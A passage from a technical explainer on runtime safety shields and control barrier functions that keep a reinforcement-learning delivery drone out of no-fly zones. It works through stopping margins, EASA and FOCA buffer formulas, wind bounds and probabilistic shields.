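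This condition is stricter than the safety game because it also blocks actions after which the drone could safely fly on but not return, but the program needs no stored table. It represents the sets as zonotopes, symmetrical shapes without dents that a computer can shift, stretch and add quickly. Hadjiloizou and colleagues chose them because grid-based reachability methods become too slow as the number of state variables grows. The flights are evidence that a small drone can run such a check in real time, but they did not test a legal boundary, since the canyon walls were physical obstacles.

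### From cells to continuous flight

A real drone's position and speed vary continuously, but the safety game must have a finite number of states. Engineers therefore divide positions and speeds into cells and treat all the states in a cell alike. For the shield to work in flight, the model must include every move possible from any state in a cell. If speeds from 7.5 to 12.5 m/s count as "speed 2" and position cells are 5 m long, the drone may advance one, two or three cells in one second, depending on its exact speed and its starting position within the cell. The still-air example had only one outcome for this action, which is correct only at exactly 10 m/s.

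Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, state the underlying theorem that if the model includes every possible move between cells, a shield for the cells is also a shield for the continuous system. Their tool only approximates these moves by simulating motion from regularly spaced points in each cell, so it may miss a move that starts between two points or needs an unusual random event. Corsi and colleagues instead calculate a set of moves that is certain to include all the real ones. Their method can block safe actions, but for a legal boundary that is better than allowing unsafe ones.

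Finer cells reduce these unnecessary blocks but use more memory. Halving the cell size in four dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 16. Brorholt and colleagues save memory by merging neighbouring cells that allow the same actions and storing the result as a decision tree. In the still-air table, for example, one entry covers all distances from n = 4 upwards.

In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024) avoid cells by writing the rules as inequalities between real numbers. Before deployment, a solver checks that at least one action satisfies all the rules in every situation. During operation, the shield picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one. For rules that depend on earlier events, their method assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, which excludes wind.

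### Limiting the speed of approach

The main alternative to a safety game is the control barrier function, which earlier examples used to keep drones away from obstacles. The filter accepts only commands for which the formula's value h satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the designer chooses. For a straight fence, h can be the drone's distance from it. The condition then means that the drone may approach at no more than γ times its distance. With γ = 0.1 per second, the limit is 10 m/s at 100 m from the fence, 5 m/s at 50 m and 1 m/s at 10 m. The drone slows down steadily and never quite arrives.

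γ also determines how hard the drone has to brake. A drone that flies exactly at the limit decelerates at γ times its current speed. With γ = 0.1, the delivery drone starts to slow down 100 m from the fence and brakes at 1 m/s². With γ = 0.5, it starts at 20 m and brakes at 5 m/s². With γ = 2, it could keep flying at 10 m/s until it was 5 m away, but it would then have to brake at 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. The drone can't brake that hard. A safety game accounts for this because its model includes the drone's braking limit, which the formula leaves out.

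#### Geofencing for aeroplanes

Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, worked out what such a filter needs on an aeroplane. They describe a flat fence by a point **r**₀ on it and an arrow **n** of length 1 that points to the permitted side. For an aircraft at position **r**,

h = **n** · (**r** − **r**₀) − ρ,

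where ρ is the distance to be kept from the fence, 15 m in their simulations. The rate of change of h depends only on the aircraft's velocity. But the filter can't command the velocity directly. It controls the forward acceleration and the rates of pitch and roll, so it can't use h as it stands.

Their first remedy was a new function, h + (1/γ) dh/dt, which is positive as long as the aircraft keeps to the speed limit. Its rate of change depends on acceleration and pitch, which the filter does control. In a simulated flight towards a vertical fence, this filter slowed the aircraft until it stopped in mid-air, which satisfies the formula but is impossible for an aeroplane. The function did not include the roll angle, and an aeroplane has to roll to turn.

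The second version subtracts a term that grows with the difference between the aircraft's actual rate of turn and the rate it needs, which leads the filter to roll the aircraft. In a simulation with another aircraft and a fence made of two flat sections, the aeroplane accelerated, climbed and turned left to avoid the other aircraft, then turned right and continued parallel to the fence. A third version calculates only a safe velocity and leaves the rest to the existing flight controller. It is simpler, but it produced larger control commands in the same test.

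None of the three versions guarantees that the commands stay within the aircraft's limits. Molnar and colleagues adjusted the parameters until the commands looked reasonable in their simulations. They also tried the second version on a detailed model of an F-16 fighter jet flown by a neural network trained with reinforcement learning. With the filter, the jet avoided another aircraft, but this test had no geofence.

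#### Checking a way out

Molnar and Ames took the idea further with other colleagues in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. Their filter starts from a backup manoeuvre that respects the aircraft's limits, in this case a level 180-degree turn away from the fence. At each moment it simulates this turn from the aircraft's present state. The safety value h is the smallest margin to any limit during the simulated turn, provided the turn finishes within the time allowed. If h is positive, the aircraft still has a way out that it can actually fly. The filter then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

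command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−βh).

Far from the boundary, λ is almost zero and the pilot has full control. When h reaches zero, λ is 1 and the aircraft carries out the backup turn. The number β sets how gradually control passes from the pilot to the backup turn.

The same test would work in the still-air example with braking as the backup manoeuvre. At n = 3 and v = 1, a program would simulate the acceleration followed by braking, find that the drone ends up at n = 0, and reject the acceleration without any table. Because braking is the best possible response in this example, the program would block exactly the same actions as the shield. With several zones, a single backup manoeuvre may fail where another would succeed, and the program would then intervene earlier than necessary.

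In September 2024, the team tested this filter on a modified F-16 in five flights with 14 test points. A human pilot tried to break the limits, which included a geofence, an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. The aircraft stayed inside the geofence and the altitude limits each time. In one test, the pilot steered towards the fence for about 25 seconds while the filter kept the aircraft parallel to it. The g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the model of the aircraft's response was too simple. When the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the filter. The filter also intervened rather far above the altitude floor.

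These flights are unusually direct evidence because the limits were airspace boundaries, not obstacles. But the model left out wind, and the filter supervised a person instead of a learned policy. A gust can also push a delivery drone sideways far more easily than a jet, which is much heavier and faster.

#### What each method handles well

| Task | Shield from a safety game | Barrier-function filter |
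|---|---|---|
| Rules that depend on earlier events | The automaton keeps track of them | Needs functions that change over time |
| Commands with continuous values | Needs a finite list of actions | Can adjust any command slightly |
| Limits on braking and turning | Part of the model | Need special care, such as a backup manoeuvre |
| Several zones at once | One computation covers them all | The combined formula may have no valid command in some states |
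| Many state variables | The number of cells soon becomes too large | Flown with 8 variables on a jet and 13 on a quadrotor |

Molnar and colleagues combine several fences (fourth row) into one formula whose value stays close to the smallest of the individual values of h. But two fences may require opposite commands, such as a left turn and a right turn, even if each would be easy to obey alone. They call it an open problem to establish, in general, when a combined formula is valid. Solving the safety game reveals such conflicts without a separate check, because it marks every state in which no action satisfies all the rules.

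For the delivery drone, a barrier function works well for a fixed ceiling or a zone with a simple outline, because it gives smooth commands and needs little memory. An automaton shield is better for a 60-second permission or a cluster of zones with dead ends between them.

### When a zone appears in flight

So far the rules have stayed the same throughout the flight. But a traffic service may close an area while the delivery drone is in the air, and the stored table will not include the new zone.

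One option is to recompute the whole shield. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that does this when its surroundings violate the assumptions in its specification. The system repairs the specification and then computes a new shield from it. For a drone, the distance it flies while waiting for the new shield matters.

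Another option is to prepare a family of shields before take-off. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) presents shields with adjustable bounds on unknown quantities. Engineers prove once that the general version is safe, and the shield tightens the bounds as more data arrives in flight. However, the safety condition has to stay the same, so this method suits refining estimates of quantities such as the drone's braking ability but not adding new zones.

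#### Combining shields prepared in advance

Corsi and colleagues deal with changing zones directly. Preparing a shield for every possible combination of zones is hopeless, because k possible zones have 2ᵏ combinations. Instead, they compute one shield for each possible zone before the mission and combine the relevant ones when they learn which zones are active. This takes two steps:

1. In each state, allow only the actions that all the relevant shields allow.
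2. Remove any state that has no action left, block all actions that could lead to it, and repeat until nothing changes.

The second step is necessary because two shields that are each correct can together block every action. For example, when a fixed-wing drone, which cannot hover, flies into a narrowing gap between two zones, the left zone's shield allows only a right turn and the right zone's shield allows only a left turn. The combined shield must therefore stop the drone from entering the gap. The same backward algorithm computes this shield, but it runs faster because the prepared shields have already excluded many transitions. The combined shield permits exactly the same actions as one computed from scratch on the same grid.

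They tested the method on a simulated ground robot with three state variables, two for its position and one for its heading. The shield had information only about a small square around the robot, in which any cell might contain an obstacle. On the coarsest grid, they prepared 400 shields instead of the 2⁴⁰⁰ needed to cover every combination of obstacles. On a personal computer with 32 GB of memory, the preparation took about 3 minutes for the coarsest grid and 19 minutes for the finest. Across 70 random navigation tasks, adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. This was up to five times faster than recomputing it, and the advantage grew with finer grids.

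The robot was meant to choose an action every 0.1 seconds, so the slower of these computations would be too slow for a real robot. The delivery drone has more time, because it needs a new shield only when a zone changes. If adapting the shield takes three seconds, the drone flies 30 m under the old one, which is acceptable if the new zone is far enough away. But the drone's shield must cover a larger area and needs at least four state variables for position and velocity in a plane, so the computation would probably take longer than in the robot test.

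Dividing the map into cells also lets the method handle unexpected closures. A set of cells can cover a new zone of any shape, and the drone can combine the shields for those cells. The closed area is slightly larger than the zone itself, because cells that lie only partly inside the zone count as closed.

#### Rules that change with time

A barrier function needs no table, so a filter can include a new fence from its next control step by adding one more formula. It can also describe moving targets and deadlines. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use this for tasks such as "visit a charging station at least once in every 90 steps" when the station itself is moving. For a single visit, their function is the time left minus the longest time the trip could take:

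b = τ − (D + wτ) / (u − d).

Here τ is the time left, D is the distance to the target, w is the target's top speed, u is the drone's top speed and d is the strongest disturbance. Suppose a drone with a top speed of 10 m/s has 60 seconds to reach a charging vehicle 100 m away, the vehicle can drive at 2 m/s, and wind can slow the drone by 2 m/s. In the worst case the drone has to cover 100 + 2 × 60 = 220 m at 8 m/s, which takes 27.5 seconds and leaves 32.5 seconds for its main task. As this spare time runs out, the filter steers the drone increasingly firmly towards the vehicle.

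Yüksel and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, with an agent that can immediately move in any direction. With two moving charging stations to choose from, the agent met the rule in 99.56% of cases during training. The success rate was 95.2% on a harder task that combined regular charging with timed visits to two randomly moving targets. Most failures were slightly late arrivals, which happen because the filter relaxes the rule when the agent cannot move fast enough to satisfy it. Each step requires solving one small optimisation problem, but the paper gives no computing times.

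Entering a closed zone is worse than reaching a charging station late, so these success rates would be too low for a no-fly rule. The formula could still help with an expiring permission. If the "target" is the nearest point outside the zone, b is the time the drone can spend inside before it has to leave. The experiments did not include this case.

#### Changing shields safely

The drone must also be in a safe state when the new shield takes over. In the robot experiments, Corsi and colleagues ensured this by treating everything outside the visible square as blocked, so the robot could always stay within the area it had already seen. If the next shield did not cover the robot's current state, the old one stayed in use until a later shield did. In some simulations, this caution left the robot stuck.

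Their proof assumes that obstacles stand still, so an area the robot has seen to be free remains free. A newly closed zone breaks this assumption. In the still-air example, suppose a closure takes effect immediately and its edge puts the drone at n = 1 while it is flying at speed 2. The drone is already in a dangerous state and will cross the boundary however quickly the computer produces a new shield, whereas at speed 1 it could still have stopped.

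If the zone appears around the drone, the rule "never be in the zone" is broken before the shield can act. Engineers need a different rule for that case, such as one requiring the drone to leave within a fixed number of steps. It is better for the drone to receive notice of the closure before it takes effect, so that the automaton can count down the remaining seconds, as it does for an expiring permission.

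## Setting the stopping margin before a boundary

The still-air example measured distance in cells and assumed that the shield always knew which cell the drone was in. A real drone reacts late, and its estimate of its own position can be several metres out. Engineers therefore need a margin in metres, the distance from the legal boundary at which the shield must already act. For a drone flying straight at the boundary, it is

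margin = vt + v²/(2a) + p + m,

where v is the drone's speed over the ground, t is the delay before it starts to brake, a is its deceleration, p is the position error and m is the map error.

### Delay and braking

A drone flying at constant speed v covers a distance vt during the delay t before it begins to brake. Computing time is only part of that delay. The latest position may be 0.1 s old when the shield reads it, and the next check may be another 0.1 s away. If the check takes 0.05 s and the drone then needs 0.25 s to swing from leaning forwards to leaning backwards, the total delay is 0.5 s, during which a drone flying at 10 m/s travels 5 m.

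Computing time can be much longer on a real drone than in simulation. Vagal, Markantonakis and Shepherd (2021), in *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, timed the same kind of geofence check in a simulator and on a real quadrotor costing less than $500. The check took 0.006 s in the simulator and 0.27 s on the drone's small computer. At 10 m/s, a drone travels 2.6 m in the extra time. Purpose-built systems are much faster. DJI (2025) gives a response time of 0.02 s for the built-in fence of its Matrice 4D.

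The braking distance v²/(2a) assumes constant deceleration, so the drone stops after v/a seconds and its average speed while braking is v/2. Stevens and Atkins use this formula for drones that can hover in *Generating Airspace Geofence Boundary Layers in Wind*, and call it conservative because air resistance also slows the drone. This is true in still air, but in a tailwind the air starts pushing the drone towards the boundary as soon as its ground speed falls below the wind speed.

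A quadrotor brakes by leaning back. If it holds its height at a tilt of θ, it decelerates at g tan θ, where g is 9.81 m/s². The running example uses 4 m/s², which requires a tilt of about 22 degrees. A small DJI quadrotor can tilt by up to 30 degrees in normal mode, according to the technical presentation *Mavic 3 Enterprise* (2025). This would give 5.7 m/s² and a braking distance of 8.8 m from 10 m/s. Wind uses up part of the tilt, because a drone has to lean into the wind to stay in place.

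Published stopping distances are longer than this ideal figure, partly because they apply to higher speeds. For the Matrice 4D, DJI gives about 20 m in typical conditions without wind and about 26 m in the worst case, when the drone is fully loaded and flying at top speed with the strongest permitted tailwind. In the worst case, the drone covers 0.3 m during its 0.02 s response time, which suggests a speed of around 15 m/s and an average deceleration of just over 4 m/s². DJI's figures are rounded, so they make 4 m/s² plausible but cannot replace tests of the actual drone.

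### Position and map errors

The running example allows 3 m for position error, which is also the standard allowance for satellite positioning in EASA's *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). DJI gives a much more cautious figure, a standard deviation of 10 m both horizontally and vertically. If errors are normally distributed with that deviation, the drone is more than 3 m closer to the boundary than its estimated position 38% of the time, and engineers would have to allow 31 m to cover 99.9% of cases. DJI may be using "standard deviation" loosely, but the choice between these figures affects the margin more than anything else in the formula.

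Real-time kinematic positioning, or RTK, uses corrections from a reference station at a known location. DJI specifies an accuracy of 0.1 m with RTK in calm or breezy conditions. This would cut the margin in the running example by almost 3 m, as long as the corrections keep arriving. If they stop while the drone is flying fast near the boundary, the drone may be too close for its larger position error. A conservative shield keeps enough distance for ordinary satellite positioning unless the designers can rule out loss of the corrections.

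Map errors arise when someone copies or redraws a boundary. Rounding a latitude in degrees to four decimal places can move a point by more than 5 m, while rounding to five keeps the error below 0.6 m. Fences that software draws around a site can be much further off. Vagal and colleagues generated 1,309 fences from OpenStreetMap data and show a conventional polygon that encloses far more land than the site. The running example uses the official coordinates at full precision and sets the map error to zero.

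### The margin for the delivery drone

The table shows the margin in three situations. All the values are illustrative.

| Situation | Delay | Braking | Position error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still air: 10 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² | 5 m | 12.5 m | 3 m | 20.5 m |
| Tailwind: 10 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² | 5 m | 16.7 m | 3 m | 24.7 m |
| Tailwind and gust: 12 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² | 6 m | 24 m | 3 m | 33 m |

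The gust adds only 2 m/s but lengthens the margin by more than 8 m, because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. If the designers planned for still air, the drone could end up 12.5 m inside the zone. The margin has to cover the strongest wind effect in the shield's model from the start, because enlarging it after a gust arrives would be too late.

The margin also depends on how fast the drone is approaching. Solving the formula for speed gives the fastest permitted approach at a distance d from the boundary:

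v = √(a²t² + 2a(d − p − m)) − at.

With the still-air values, this speed is 10 m/s at 20.5 m, 5.7 m/s at 10 m and 2.5 m/s at 5 m. At 3 m it is zero, because the drone may already be at the boundary. The drone can therefore still deliver a parcel to a customer who lives 10 m from the no-fly zone if it approaches slowly.

The safety game behind an automaton shield already accounts for braking, and for delay too if the model includes it. When it covers both, engineers should enlarge the forbidden zone only by the position and map errors, 3 m in this case. If they enlarged it by the full 20.5 m, the game would add the 17.5 m for braking and delay a second time, and the drone would start braking 38 m from the real boundary.

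For a fixed-wing drone, Stevens and Atkins set the still-air margin to the turning radius, which is the airspeed divided by the turn rate. At 20 m/s and 0.5 radians per second, that is 40 m. With a tailwind of 5 m/s, their formula for the forward distance during the turn gives 57 m, because the wind pushes the aircraft toward the boundary as it turns.

### The margin below a ceiling

For a ceiling, v is the drone's climb rate. The Mavic 3 Enterprise climbs at up to 6 m/s in normal mode. With a delay of 0.5 s, vertical braking at 3 m/s² and a height error of 1 m, the margin is 3 + 6 + 1 = 10 m. A drone climbing at full speed towards a 120 m ceiling must start levelling off at 110 m. If an updraft raises the climb rate to 8 m/s, the margin grows to 4 + 10.7 + 1 = 15.7 m.

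A drone in level flight can cruise higher. If the same updraft lifts it at 2 m/s before the autopilot reacts, it needs a margin of 1 + 0.7 + 1 = 2.7 m and could cruise at 117 m. For the Matrice 4D, DJI gives vertical braking distances of about 2 m in typical conditions and 4 m in the worst case.

EASA allows a height error of 1 m for a barometer and 4 m for satellite positioning, and warns that satellite heights may be unreliable between tall buildings. A barometer estimates height from air pressure, which near the ground falls by about 1 hectopascal for every 8 m of height. If the weather raises the pressure by half a hectopascal after take-off, the drone is 4 m higher than its barometer indicates. With that 4 m error, the margin in the updraft is 18.7 m. EASA's 1 m allowance covers a pressure rise of only about 0.12 hectopascals, so a long flight in changing weather needs either a larger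 margin or pressure updates from the ground.

Xu (2018), in *EU H2020 GAUSS Project. Geo-Fencing Software System*, explains that satellite receivers measure height above an ellipsoid, a smooth mathematical model of the earth. This can differ from height above sea level by tens of metres, and the difference varies from place to place. It is too large for any sensible margin to cover, so engineers have to correct it in the software. For a ceiling measured from the ground, they must also add the terrain map's error to the margin.

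### When a corridor is too narrow

A corridor needs a margin on each side, so its critical width, at which the margins meet and leave no permitted position, is the sum of the two. For the delivery drone, this is 41 m in still air. In a steady crosswind, only the downwind side needs the tailwind margin, so the critical width is 20.5 + 24.7 = 45.2 m. If the wind can blow from either side, it is 49.3 m, and with the gust it is 66 m.

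These widths assume that the policy may turn towards the side at 10 m/s at any moment. A shield that limits sideways speed separately can use much narrower corridors. If the drone never moves sideways faster than 2 m/s, each still-air margin is 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5 m, and the critical width falls to 9 m. The drone could move sideways at up to 8 m/s on the centre line of a 30 m corridor. In a corridor narrower than 6 m, the position error alone uses up the whole width, even for a hovering drone.

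A drone needs more room at a bend because its forward speed carries it towards the outer wall. A drone that flies at 10 m/s and accelerates sideways at 4 m/s² follows a curve with a radius of 25 m. If the corridor is too narrow for that curve, the drone has to slow down before the bend.

Permitted areas with a narrow passage cause a similar problem. Stevens and Atkins show two large areas joined by a short channel. When they move every edge inwards by the margin, the new edges cross in the channel and the outline becomes invalid. Their algorithm finds the crossings, discards every piece that is too close to the original boundary and returns two separate areas. A drone that takes off in one cannot reach the other, even though the original map allows the flight.

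### The official method

In the European Union, many drone flights outside the low-risk "open" category need an authorisation based on a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). EASA's version divides the site into nested regions. The drone flies normally inside the flight geography. The contingency volume surrounds this region, and a drone that enters it has to turn back, stop or land. The ground risk buffer is a strip on the ground surrounding both, and a drone that fails completely should come down within it. Operators must also surround any excluded area inside the flight geography with a contingency volume and a ground risk buffer.

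For a multirotor drone that stops and hovers, EASA's sample calculation for the width of the contingency volume is

S = S_GNSS + S_Pos + S_K + V₀t_R + V₀²/(2g tan Θ).

The fixed allowances are 3 m for satellite positioning (S_GNSS), 3 m for the autopilot's position-holding error (S_Pos) and 1 m for the map (S_K). V₀ is the maximum operating speed, t_R is the reaction time and Θ is the maximum tilt. For a drone at 10 m/s with a one-second reaction time and a tilt of 45 degrees, the width is 3 + 3 + 1 + 10 + 5.1 = 22.1 m.

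This is close to the running example's 20.5 m, but largely by coincidence. EASA allows twice the reaction time because a human pilot has to respond, though it permits a shorter time for automatic systems. But a 45-degree tilt brakes more than twice as hard as the running example assumes. The official formula gives 25.8 m with the Mavic's 30-degree limit, and 24.5 m with the running example's delay and braking.

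Operators should do the calculation themselves, because EASA's sample form for a similar drone gives 34.5 m even though the inputs printed on it add up to 19.6 m. Operators may also replace the standard allowances if they have evidence for better ones. EASA adds the errors together. If the three fixed errors were independent, their root sum of squares would be √(3² + 3² + 1²) = 4.4 m instead of 7 m, but the plain sum also covers the case in which all three point towards the boundary.

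#### How the formula treats wind

The formula for the contingency volume does not include wind speed. The application form defines the operating speed as an airspeed, so a drone flying at 10 m/s through the air with a 5 m/s tailwind covers the ground at 15 m/s. If the operator enters this ground speed instead, the width rises from 22.1 m to 33.5 m, even if braking is unaffected. The 3 m allowed for holding position may cover part of the wind's effect, but this allowance is small. Stevens and Atkins cite an analysis of multirotor flight in wind that recommends allowing 15 m horizontally and 5 m vertically for deviations from the planned path.

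The Swiss aviation regulator, FOCA, uses the same formula in *How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025) and credits it to the German authority. It also offers a cautious rule of thumb, the distance flown in ten seconds at cruising speed, which is 100 m for the delivery drone. DJI also recommends at least 100 m between the fence where its drone turns back and the fence where its motors stop.

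A prototype of NASA's drone traffic system gave every flight a fence 30 m away, horizontally and vertically. In *Feasibility of Varying Geo-Fence around an Unmanned Aircraft Operation*, D'Souza, Ishihara and colleagues examined whether a simple algorithm could instead use the drone's performance and the wind to calculate the distance. In the paper's examples, 30 m would be enough for a delivery drone in a tailwind but 3 m too short with a gust.

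#### Height and the ground risk buffer

EASA's vertical margin is the sum of 1 m for the barometer, 0.7 × V₀t_R for the reaction and V₀²/(2g) for the manoeuvre. At 10 m/s, the margin is 1 + 7 + 5.1 = 13.1 m, so the flight geography under a 120 m ceiling could reach no higher than 106.9 m. EASA assumes that the drone pitches up by 45 degrees and converts all its forward speed into height. FOCA calculates the reaction term from the climb rate instead, so the Mavic, which climbs at 6 m/s, needs only 12.1 m.

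The simplest rule makes the ground risk buffer as wide as the contingency volume is high, plus half the drone's size. For a drone 1.5 m across, with a flight geography 100 m high and a contingency volume 113.1 m high, the buffer is 113.1 + 0.75 = 113.9 m wide. For multirotors, EASA also accepts a ballistic calculation, V₀√(2H/g) plus half the drone's size, where V₀ is the drone's speed and H is the height of the contingency volume. The first term is the horizontal distance the drone travels if its motors stop and it falls without air resistance. In this example, the calculation gives a buffer 48.8 m wide.

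Wind appears only in the formula for a drone that comes down by parachute:

S = V₀t_P + V_wind H/V_z.

Here t_P is the time the parachute takes to open, V_wind is the highest wind speed at which the operator flies, and V_z is the rate of descent. If the parachute opens in one second and the drone descends at 5 m/s, the buffer is 77.9 m in a 3 m/s wind and 236 m in a 10 m/s wind. A parachute softens the impact, but in strong wind it requires a much larger buffer.

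EASA treats every entry into the contingency volume as an abnormal situation, but a shield may brake the drone several times on an ordinary flight. If the operator counts this braking as normal flying, the shield has to stop the drone before it leaves the flight geography, and the contingency volume is kept in case the shield fails. The distances then add up to 20.5 + 22.1 = 42.6 m.

### How much space the margins take

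A given margin removes a larger share of a smaller area. If the permitted area is a square with sides of length L, a margin M along every side leaves a square with sides of L − 2M. The table shows the share of the area that each margin removes. The row with the ground risk buffer applies where all three regions must fit inside the square, as on a fenced site that the operator keeps clear of other people.

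| Margin on each side | 100 m square | 200 m square | 500 m square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.5 m (still air) | 65% | 37% | 16% |
| 24.7 m (tailwind) | 74% | 43% | 19% |
| 33 m (tailwind and gust) | 88% | 55% | 25% |
| 22.1 m (EASA contingency volume) | 69% | 39% | 17% |
| 42.6 m (shield plus contingency volume) | 98% | 67% | 31% |
| 70.9 m (contingency volume plus ballistic buffer) | 100% | 92% | 49% |
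| 100 m (FOCA's rule of thumb) | 100% | 100% | 64% |

The margin removes even more space at sharp corners. In Stevens and Atkins's method, a margin of M moves a corner with angle θ inwards by M/sin(θ/2). With a 20.5 m margin, a right-angled corner moves by 29 m and a 30-degree corner by 79 m. When they tested the method on three million random polygons, it often found no usable area in polygons with only three to six corners, mainly because these were too small for the margin.

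Flying slowly recovers much of the space. At 5 m/s the still-air margin is only 8.6 m, which removes 32% of the 100 m square instead of 65%. A shield that lowers the speed limit as the drone nears the boundary closes only the outer 3 m, or 12% of the square. The drone can use the rest as long as it slows down near the edges. Slowing down makes the flight take longer, and the shield will often intervene if the policy has learned to fly at 10 m/s everywhere.

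## Keeping the limits when the wind is uncertain

The 33 m margin for a gusty tailwind is based on a guess that no gust adds more than 2 m/s to the delivery drone's speed. Nobody can check this guess before take-off, so designers have to choose how the shield's model represents wind. They can set a worst-case bound, accept a small probability of a breach, or let software learn the bound during the flight.

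| Treatment of wind | What the shield promises | When the promise lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | No breach in any wind up to the bound | The wind exceeds the bound |
| Accepted probability | A breach probability below a chosen figure over a chosen time | Gusts come more often, or last longer, than the model assumes |
| Bound learned in flight | No breach while the wind stays within the current estimate | The wind changes faster than the estimate |

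### A worst-case bound

Adding wind to the still-air example requires only one change. In each step, after the drone moves, the wind may push it one more cell towards the boundary. This push represents the part of the wind that the autopilot does not cancel.

If the drone can only slow down and stop, no state is safe forever. A drone hovering at n = 1 crosses the boundary with the next push, a drone at n = 2 crosses after two pushes, and so on. The backward algorithm keeps marking states until it has marked the whole map.

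Suppose the drone can also back away at one cell per step. At n = 1 and speed 0, backing away at worst leaves it where it is. At speed 1 it must brake to 0 before backing away, and a push during that step reduces n by 1, so it needs n ≥ 2. At speed 2 it needs n ≥ 4. From n = 4, braking to speed 1 takes it to n = 2 if a push comes, and braking to 0 takes it to n = 1 if another comes. It can then hold its position by backing away.

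| | Still air | With wind |
|---|---|---|
| Speed 1 is safe from | n = 1 | n = 2 |
| Speed 2 is safe from | n = 2 | n = 4 |
| The shield lets the drone hover from | n = 1 | n = 2 |
| The shield lets the drone continue at speed 2 from | n = 4 | n = 7 |

With 5 m cells, the drone must drop below full speed 15 m earlier than in still air. It must not hover in the last legal cell, because a push from the wind would carry it outside the limits.

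If the wind can push the drone two cells per step but the drone can back away only one, every state becomes dangerous again. The safe set is empty whenever the wind bound exceeds the drone's retreat speed.

In *BRACE*, Choi, Schmid and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for barrier-function filters. A filter that works in still air has a threshold wind speed. Up to that speed, every safe state has a command that meets the filter's condition. In any stronger wind, some safe state has no such command if the wind comes from the wrong direction. In their example, the vehicle's top speed is 2 and the wind blows at 2.75. When the vehicle is upwind of an obstacle, it drifts towards it at 0.75 even while retreating at full speed. The filter's condition limits the speed of approach to twice the distance to the obstacle, so no command meets it within 0.375 of the obstacle.

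A high bound protects against more winds but can stop the drone from doing its job. In *LBA-CBF* (2026), AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues simulated a quadrotor that had to pass through five gates while the wind repeatedly reversed and an unknown payload added 30% to its mass. A filter built for the worst case prevented collisions in all 26 runs, but only because it made the drone climb out of the test area within 0.35 seconds, so the drone never reached the goal. For fixed-wing aircraft in an unknown, changing wind, conservative bounds shrink the set of safe states and may leave the planner with no feasible route, according to *Airspeed Forward-Invariance for Unpowered Fixed-Wing Aircraft* (2026).

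Better low-level control can reduce the wind effect that the bound must cover. In *GustPilot* (2026), a learned policy sent velocity commands to a 50 g Crazyflie quadrotor flying through fan-generated wind of up to 7 m/s. During training, the policy earned higher rewards with a low-level controller designed to resist wind than with a standard one. The setup has the same layers as the delivery drone, but the tests evaluated navigation rather than a shield.

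Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) don't use a shield in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*. Their policy can only switch between controllers that share one mathematical certificate, which proves that no sequence of switches takes the drone out of a chosen set of states. The proof holds for a nominal model of the drone, and they examined wind only in simulation. A designer who needs a guarantee that covers wind would still have to add a bound for it to the proof.

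### Accepting a small probability of a breach

A worst-case model treats a gust that comes once a year like one that comes every minute. A probabilistic shield instead gives each gust a probability. Designers choose a horizon of h steps and a threshold ε, and the shield blocks an action only if the probability of a breach within the horizon would exceed ε even if the drone then flew as safely as possible.

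The calculation works backwards, like the safety game, but with probabilities instead of marks. A forbidden state has risk 1. With no steps left, every other state has risk 0. For the rest,

risk(s, h) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1),

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a takes the drone from state s to state s′. The running time grows in proportion to the number of states, actions and steps.

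Most such models need a finite horizon. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* explains that an event with a small probability in every step will almost certainly happen eventually if the flight never ends. Designers can set the horizon to the length of the mission or the expected battery life.

In the windy cell example, suppose each step has an independent 5% chance of a push, and the drone can only hover. The table gives the probability that the drone crosses the boundary within 20 steps.

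| Starting distance | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|
| n = 1 | 64% |
| n = 2 | 26% |
| n = 3 | 7.5% |
| n = 4 | 1.6% |
| n = 5 | 0.3% |

With a threshold of 5%, the drone may hover at n = 4 or beyond, but a threshold of zero would require it to stay at n = 21 or beyond, because 20 pushes in a row are possible, though extremely unlikely.

#### The grid demonstration

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, tested such shields in the grid of buildings described earlier, where the wind has a 5% chance of displacing the drone. Each cell has its own wind direction. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and used thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

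| Setting | Path the policy learned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | The shortest and narrowest passage | Lower than with either threshold above zero |
| Threshold 0.05 or 0.03 | Between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls | Highest, and learned fastest |
| Threshold 0 | All the way around the building | Lower than with either threshold above zero |

Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions during training. The two shields that allowed some risk helped the policy learn by removing the worst routes from the search while leaving a reasonably direct one available. The shield with threshold 0 blocked that route as well.

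These results come from one small simulated map, and the shield's model used the same wind as the simulator. They show that a small tolerance can remove a long detour, but not that 3% is a sensible tolerance for a no-fly zone. If each flight had a 3% risk of entering the zone, an operator could expect about 30 breaches in 1,000 flights.

#### When gusts last longer than a step

The table for the hovering drone assumes that each push is independent of the last, but real gusts often last several seconds. If pushes instead come in blocks of four steps, and each block has a 5% chance of being windy, the average number of pushes in 20 steps is still one. But a single windy block carries a drone from n = 4 across the boundary, and the probability of at least one such block in 20 steps is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%, compared with 1.6% for independent pushes. A designer can correct this by adding the state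 of the gust to the model, though this increases the number of states.

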